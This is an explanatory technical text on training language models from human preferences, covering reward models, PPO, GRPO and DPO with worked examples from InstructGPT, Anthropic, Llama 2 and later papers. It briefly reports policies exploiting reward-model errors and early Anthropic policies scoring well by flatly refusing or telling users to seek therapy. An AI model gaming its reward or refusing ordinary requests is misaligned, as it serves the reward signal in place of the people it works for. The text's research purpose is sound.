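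The model that copied was more often accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which often mixed up names or facts. The annotators' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a good strategy. But this doesn't explain why annotators so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators worked quickly by checking whether a summary matched the source word for word.

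Agreement figures support this suspicion. On the Reddit task, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and an annotator agreed only 38% of the time according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. The model had learned the annotators' preferences, which differed from those the researchers meant to teach.

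Part of the trouble came from following the earlier advice to keep collecting feedback during training. This did seem to help on summaries, where annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained only on early data in 64% of Reddit comparisons and 65% of news comparisons. However, it required a constant supply of quick answers, and by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by collecting a large set of comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then starting again with samples from the new policy.

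### Better labelling for summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this recommendation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They wanted to improve on the usual ways of training and testing summarisers, which are poor proxies for quality. Supervised training treats an invented fact much like an unusual synonym, and ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference.

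They also wanted to close the gap between researchers and annotators, so they gave annotators detailed instructions, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work against the researchers' judgements. Annotators now compared two summaries at a time, with no pressure to answer immediately. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones, but annotators' agreement with researchers was no longer lower than researchers' agreement with each other.

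The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, not many more than before. The samples came from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written summaries and other baselines. Stiennon and colleagues started from models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on summaries.

Annotators preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger trained model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. Correcting for length lowered its win rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. In a separate test on a seven-point scale, 45% of the larger trained model's summaries got the top mark, compared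 with 23% of the human-written ones. The same model, trained only on Reddit, also wrote news summaries nearly as good as the human-written references.

The labelling may not explain all of this, because Stiennon and colleagues changed several other things at once. Their models were much larger, they started from supervised fine-tuning, and they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. How annotators rated copied text is cleaner evidence of their judgement, since it does not depend on the trained model's quality. Ziegler's annotators had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In the new evaluations, simple copying did poorly on Reddit. Filtering the posts may explain some of this reversal, because it probably removed many bad human-written summaries, but a change this large suggests that the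 annotators were also judging differently.

The new annotators still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers checked these choices by hand and generally agreed with them, so some of what had looked like careless labelling in 2019 was probably a fair judgement of weak reference summaries.

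## The three-stage pipeline for language models

For InstructGPT, OpenAI took the method it had used for summaries and applied it to almost any request a customer might type. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Most of their prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. About 46% of these prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and only 4% asked for a summary.

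| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied | What the stage trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt | the language model |
| Reward modelling | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | a separate network with 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing | the language model again |

### Written answers, then ranked ones

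A team of about 40 contractors wrote and ranked the answers. They also had to write the earliest prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3.

In supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the written answers for 16 passes. After the first pass, it was overfitting, as measured by how well it predicted held-out answers. But further passes still improved its reward model scores and the contractors' ratings, so they used the reward model's scores to choose the final supervised model.

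The reward model was again a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The contractors ranked several answers at once because this was faster than judging pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

These pairs are not independent, although the Bradley-Terry likelihood assumes they are. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them.

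Ranking also hides some information. A contractor who puts answers in order cannot report a cycle, even if separate comparisons would have produced one.

### The objective

In the third stage, the policy π generates answers y to prompts x, and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ]

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence defined earlier. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the program estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. It charges the penalty token by token, and the charges add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer.

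InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If the policy makes an answer 1,000 times more probable than the reference policy does, the penalty is 0.02 · log 1,000, or about 0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer with a reward 0.14 higher wins about 53% of comparisons, so a barely noticeable improvement is enough to offset the penalty for a very large change in probability. In a 200-token answer, raising each token's probability by an average of 3.5% makes the whole answer 1,000 times more likely.

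A low β leaves the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors, while a high β preserves the supervised model's faults. The penalty also keeps answers varied, according to Guo and Xiong's 2024 online introduction to preference optimisation. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

The penalty did not protect everything the model had learned in pretraining. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax. Raising β lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two reading benchmarks they tested. It worked better to keep training on some pretraining text, which adds a term to the objective:

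γ · E[ log π(pretraining text) ]

Adding this extra term with γ at 27.8 removed most of the losses, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with the extra term.

### How PPO changes the policy

PPO compares each answer's reward with an expected reward, since almost any answer to an easy prompt may get a high reward. A second trained network, the value network, predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. If the value network predicts 0.3 and the answer gets 1.0 after the penalty, the advantage is 0.7, and PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable. If the answer gets 0.1, the advantage is −0.2, and PPO makes them less probable. In practice, PPO estimates an advantage for each token by combining the value network's predictions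 at different points in the answer.

PPO also limits how much it learns from one batch of answers. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ between the two bounds. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. When the advantage is positive, there is nothing more to gain once the token is 20% more probable than before. When it is negative, there is nothing more to gain once the token is 20% less probable. Clipping restrains each update, while the KL penalty restrains the total drift from the reference policy over the whole run.

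InstructGPT's policies each generated about 256,000 answers in batches of 512, so each prompt came up about eight times. Four networks have to be available during this stage:

- the policy, which training changes
- the value network, which training also changes and which starts as a copy of the reward model
- the reward model, which stays fixed
- the reference policy, which also stays fixed

### A small model against a large one

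Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. Most of the test prompts had been written by customers for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

Some of InstructGPT's lead came from supervised fine-tuning. The fairest test of the other two stages compares the largest InstructGPT model with a supervised model of the same size, and InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, a small fraction of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

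The small InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so its win does not mean it knew more than GPT-3. The larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3 there. On tasks where the answer should only use information in the prompt, InstructGPT models invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

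During training, the contractors prioritised helping the user over avoiding harm. The resulting models usually followed instructions, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

### Separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic tried to train models to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and saw two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the rejected one. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The policy started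 without supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on the other, although large models trained on both learned both fairly well. Some early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues blamed their data collection. Because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task always continued with the more harmful reply, the data rarely contained a thoughtful response to a harmful request, and a policy could easily score well by flatly refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. They recommended that others have crowdworkers pick the better reply in both tasks.

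Bai and colleagues also updated the models about once a week for five weeks, to collect comparisons between good replies, which the starting model rarely produced. Each round, crowdworkers compared replies from the latest policies, and the researchers added these comparisons to the existing data and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They call this "online" training, although the reward model stays fixed within each round while the policy learns.

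To test whether the newer data helped, they trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the starting model. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from a model that showed the best of several samples, and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting data from better models, but it doesn't show how much the weekly policies alone contributed.

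Anthropic's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, making the penalty less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They also found that for much of training the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

Guo and Xiong suggest that Anthropic could use a smaller penalty weight than OpenAI because it collected human feedback more often. This is plausible because fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that the policy has started to exploit. However, Meta also collected comparisons weekly for Llama 2 and used weights of 0.005 and 0.01. Meta rescaled its rewards before applying the penalty, so the same β would have had a different effect in the two projects.

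### Two reward models and a margin

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, using far more preference data than OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta stopped collecting written answers after 27,540 because the supervised model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. It put the effort into preferences instead and collected about 1.4 million comparisons.

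Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which can conflict, and combined their scores in a way that prevented a very helpful answer from making up for being unsafe. The policy received the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise it received the helpfulness score.

Annotators also recorded how much better the chosen answer was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these ratings to add a margin m to the loss:

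loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference. If the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clearly different answers. But it makes the gap between two rewards larger than the log-odds of a choice, so the rewards can no longer be interpreted as Bradley-Terry scores.

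The reward models were much more accurate on clear cases than on close ones. The helpfulness model scored the annotator's choice higher 81% of the time when the annotator had rated it "significantly better", but only 55% of the time when the rating was "negligibly better", and it averaged 63%. Meta argues that the clear cases matter most for training. People also agree with each other less on close pairs, so some of these errors reflect disagreement between annotators.

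Meta trained five versions of its chat model. The first few used only rejection sampling. Meta drew the samples from the largest model and trained the smaller models on its best answers too. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because Meta had trained it only on samples from the version before it. Meta then included the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says solved the problem, though it gives no figures. For the last version, it added PPO after rejection sampling.

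In human evaluations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so the two were about equal. The prompts did not include coding or reasoning, and *Llama 2* does not show how much each change to the pipeline contributed.

### Labels written by a model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human choices about harmlessness with a language model's choices. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness, which Anthropic used to train a helpful starting model with ordinary RLHF. This model then answered harmful requests, critiqued its answers using a short list of principles (the "constitution"), and revised the answers accordingly. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revised answers.

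Next, the fine-tuned model generated pairs of answers to harmful requests. For each pair, another language model selected the answer that better fitted one of the principles. Anthropic trained a reward model on these labels and the human helpfulness comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning as before.

The labels were probabilities rather than binary choices. If the labelling model gives answer A a probability of 0.7, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. With a single human choice, widening the gap in favour of the chosen answer always lowers the loss. The probabilities are only useful if the labelling model's confidence is accurate.

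AI labels cost much less than human ones and spare people from reading harmful text. The labels also give more influence to whoever writes the principles, and the labelling model's mistakes become part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Anthropic's Claude 3 and the smaller open model Starling-7B among models trained with AI feedback.

### Memory, instability and missing details

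Guo and Xiong list memory use among the main complaints about PPO. For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and the reference policy each have 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The reward model and value network have 6 billion parameters each and add 12 gigabytes apiece, for a total of 724 gigabytes. Training also requires memory for higher-precision copies of the weights being updated and for the optimiser's state. A reward model and value network as large as the policy would have raised the 724 gigabytes to 1,400. Ouyang and colleagues chose smaller ones partly to save compute, and their early tests suggested that the resulting policies were equally good.

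Generating answers efficiently during training is also difficult. Meta split its model's weights across many machines to save memory, which made generation about 20 times slower. To reduce the slowdown, its engineers gathered the weights on each machine before generation and freed the memory afterwards. One PPO iteration with the largest model took about 330 seconds on average, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations per model, so PPO on the largest model took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

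Training can also be unstable, and results can depend heavily on the settings. Bai and colleagues had to stop some runs early because they became unstable, particularly with smaller models. They suspect this happened because their reward models were trained on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which differ from those of small models. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter reward models were less stable than its smaller ones. Training the reward model for more than one pass over the data quickly made it worse, but changing its learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

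There is less direct evidence that the code is hard to reproduce. Guo and Xiong wrote that other groups had not widely reproduced the success of the strongest closed models, and they blamed PPO's instability and its need for many samples. The published descriptions also leave out important details. For example, Anthropic restarted from the initial model each time it trained a new policy, but Guo and Xiong could not tell whether OpenAI did the same. Differences in data could also explain much of the gap, so a group with perfect code could still have fallen short. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and Lambert notes that open projects could not afford preference data costing between $100,000 and $1 million.

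### Removing the value network

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works without a value network. Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V2 as one of the models trained with it. The policy generates a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The group's average reward replaces the value network's prediction, so the advantage of answer i is

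A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are therefore 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO then uses the same clipped update as PPO and keeps the KL penalty, but subtracts it in the loss instead of from each reward.

A Bradley-Terry reward model's zero point can differ from one prompt to the next, so its scores are best compared between answers to the same prompt. PPO's value network has to learn these differences, while GRPO cancels them by subtracting the mean reward of the answers sampled for each prompt.

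Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify for learned rewards. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would pick the best answer over the worst 88% of the time with the larger rewards, but only 50.5% of the time with the smaller ones. GRPO can therefore train just as strongly on differences that hardly anyone would notice, including errors in the reward model. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt except through the KL penalty.

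The basic version of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't distinguish a good opening from a bad ending, whereas a value network may be able to. GRPO saves memory but needs several answers per prompt, so generation takes more compute. It still needs a reward model unless a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

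## Direct preference optimisation

GRPO removes the value network, but developers still have to train a reward model and generate answers throughout reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) requires neither. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained the policy on preference pairs with a loss very similar to the one used for reward models, and argued that this solves the same problem as RLHF.

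### Ranked answers without PPO

Two other groups had trained language models on ranked answers without PPO a few weeks earlier. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, collected several answers to each prompt, from the model itself or from other sources such as ChatGPT and human writers, and ranked them with a reward model. They scored each answer by the average log-probability per token, p, that the model in training gave it. For every pair of answers, the loss is

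max(0, p(worse) − p(better))

RRHF's ranking loss for a pair of answers is zero once the better answer has the higher score. RRHF also uses the ordinary supervised loss on the best answer in each group. It needs one or two networks during training, compared with PPO's four. When annotators compared its answers with those of a PPO-trained model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, RRHF won 27% of comparisons, tied 48% and lost 25%. The trained model's rewards were close to those of the best answers in its training groups, so it may mostly have learned to imitate the best of several samples.

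Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a similar idea to Reddit summaries. Their loss is

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ · log π(target)

When δ is 1, as in the experiments, the first term pushes the two probabilities apart until the chosen summary is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term, with weight λ, trains the model on a good summary and keeps it close to its supervised starting point.

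In the main version, the supervised model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a separate model with 11 billion parameters ranked them. Raters preferred the resulting 770-million-parameter model to the 6-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues in 66% of comparisons. But its summaries were longer, averaging 37 words against 33, and at equal length the two models did about equally well.

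Zhao and colleagues also tried training directly on the human choices, without a ranking model. The model's summaries kept getting longer during training, perhaps because the summaries in the dataset came from other models. The researchers still had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop training.

Both losses push probabilities into the right order, and the developer picks the margin δ. Neither loss comes from a model of how people choose, whereas Rafailov and colleagues derived theirs from the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective.

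### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. For a single prompt x, RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, where E is again the average over the policy's responses:

minimise E[ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

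minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the expression under π were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. They add up to

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over all responses y

Dividing by this normaliser gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The objective is now to minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the policy affects only the divergence. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, which makes π* the optimal policy.

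The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is an example with three possible responses and β at 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
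| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The normaliser is 0.50 + 0.82 + 1.48, or about 2.79. The best policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the objective. The reference policy scores 0.70, and a policy that always answers C scores 0.39.

This solution was known before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal and more recent papers on language models by Korbak, Go and others. The formula was hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

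### From the formula to a loss

DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, log Z is 1.03, and adding it to the three log-ratios gives back the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

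r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

For C and B, this is 0.97 − (−0.03), or 1, which is the true difference between their rewards. The probability that people choose y₁ over y₂ is σ of this difference. It now depends only on the best policy and the reference policy, so developers can fit a policy to people's choices directly. They replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and minimise

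loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

averaged over the preference pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1. The margin is 0.1 · (2 + 1), or 0.3. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.3), or 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

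These log-ratios mean that the chosen response is 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one 0.37 times as probable. With β at 0.1, even changes this large raise the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response from 50% to only 57%. For that probability to reach 73%, the log-ratios have to differ by 10.

The loss is simple to calculate. The program runs the policy and the reference policy on both responses, then adds up the log-probabilities each policy assigns to each response's tokens. Training doesn't require generating text. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers can calculate the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance, which halves peak memory use.

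Ideally, the reference policy generates the pairs of responses and people label them. In practice, developers usually want to reuse existing datasets. If the model that generated the responses is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy, so that the responses are at least fairly typical of that policy.

### What one update does

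The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · w · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight w is

w = σ( β · log-ratio of rejected − β · log-ratio of chosen )

This is the probability that the current policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.43 in the example above. It falls to 0.05 when the margin is 3 in the right direction and rises to 0.95 when the margin is 3 in the wrong direction. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, including those the annotator mislabelled.

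Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could make the model produce incoherent text. They tested a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On Reddit posts, the resulting model produced summaries that consisted almost entirely of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so unlikelihood training can keep lowering the probability of rejected responses even as the text becomes incoherent. In DPO, by contrast, the weight shrinks as the margin grows.

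The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

### The implicit reward

DPO's implicit reward is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits a Bradley-Terry reward to people's choices, using the policy's own probabilities to compute that reward. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this. According to Lambert, people often miss this and think DPO trains only a policy.

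Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form does not rule out any preferences, provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and the trained policy can be any distribution. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model leaves this constant free, but DPO fixes it, because exactly one of the rewards that differ only in this way is an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example with A, B and C, its values are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

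### The original experiments

The most controlled test of DPO used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large had to continue openings of 2 to 8 tokens into positive reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. They then trained 22 policies with several methods and settings, and plotted each policy's average true reward against its divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence.

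*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that PPO did worse here because its reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data, was relatively weak. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores. That version had a perfect reward and the same objective as DPO, so it must have lost because it optimised the objective less well with the settings used.

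The DPO paper's summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the human preference data collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons, and PPO won 57% at its best setting. When the model sampled words more randomly, PPO's win rate dropped sharply and DPO's dropped less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summary 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

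GPT-4's judgements depended on its prompt. It preferred DPO to PPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when also asked to consider conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because its results were generally closer to people's judgements. They checked this with 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, who preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgements. This is decent evidence that DPO was at least as good as PPO on this task, but not that it was much better, especially as most summary pairs were judged twice.

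The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence about PPO. It used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen answers. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The only PPO model tested was a public one, and it did not beat the base Pythia model at any setting tried. The paper therefore used the best of 128 answers as a rough proxy for PPO.

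The judge, GPT-4, also made mistakes. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly said nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen answer, "11", as direct and accurate.

DPO got these results with almost no tuning. β was 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. No model had more than 6 billion parameters, so the experiments could not show whether DPO would work as well on much larger ones.

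### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent π*. The preference data also have to cover the responses that matter. If these conditions hold and there is enough data, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. None of the conditions strictly holds in practice, but not every violation makes the two methods produce different policies.

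Like DPO, reward models in the classic pipeline normally assume Bradley-Terry, so cyclic preferences and divided annotators cause problems for both methods. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that the damage is greater for DPO because a flexible reward model can absorb most of the error, although this result assumes that some reward available to the model is almost correct. DPO can also work well when choices do not follow Bradley-Terry. In the IMDb test, the classifier always picked the more positive review, even when the difference was tiny, whereas a Bradley-Terry annotator would sometimes have picked the other one.

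Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence has another hidden condition. They claim DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response.

Suppose there are two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. If the better response's reward is higher by 1 and β is 1, the best RLHF policy gives the better response a probability of 0.23. The DPO loss falls as this probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23, even though the worse response remains more probable.

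This is a problem for anyone who assumes that a falling loss means the model now prefers the better response, but it affects RLHF as well as DPO. The equation for the difference between two rewards holds whichever response is more probable, so with accurate data the DPO loss also reaches its minimum at 0.23. The poor result comes from the objective that both methods share, and the obvious remedies are a lower β or a better reference policy. Yang and colleagues instead add a constraint that favours the chosen response.

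### Policies that cannot represent the best solution

The derivation allowed the policy to be any distribution, with a separate probability for each response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how this can make the two methods produce different policies, even with unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

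If the policy can't represent π*, DPO and RLHF with an accurate reward model can produce very different policies. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the observed choices, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. RLHF finds the representable policy with the highest objective value.

In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Making A more probable therefore makes B less probable. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people choose A in 73% of these.

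With β at 1, DPO fits these choices by setting θ to about 1. This gives A a probability of 0.67, C 0.24, and B, the best response, only 0.09. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. With unlimited data, a separate reward model could learn all three rewards even if only a small share of comparisons involved B. RLHF would then set θ to about −1 and give B a probability of roughly two thirds. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most comparisons had been between A and B, so its success here depends on which pairs the developer collected.

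A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and it is hard to tell how often something similar happens in models with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues tested a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data. These numbers can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, so the policy does not have to distort its probabilities to fit that part.

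The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 25% of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by AI, the DPO version answered 27% correctly and the AuxDPO version 39%. The gain is large, but the comparison did not include RLHF with a reward model, so it does not show that AuxDPO closed a gap between DPO and RLHF. AuxDPO's extra numbers may also have helped for other reasons, for example by absorbing noise in the labels.

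A separate reward model can fail to represent the true reward too. Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

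They tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, using a version of DPO that used fresh responses and another model to supply the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better.

The case that favours RLHF may be the more common one for models of equal size, because the policy has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, whereas a policy has to give the right probability to every token, which means anticipating how good the rest of the response is likely to be. Shi and colleagues also found that learning the policy directly can take more data. In a simple theoretical task where the reward depends on only k of d features, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion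 to k · log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k · log d is about 69, while d is 1,000.

This advantage depends on the reward being simple in this way and on an estimator designed to exploit that simplicity. The more practical test used GPT-2-large, trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. As the data became scarcer, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward.

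### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of A and B. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, but policies with probabilities of about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, or 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, have the same loss. Because C isn't in the dataset, its probability depends on how the network generalises from A and B.

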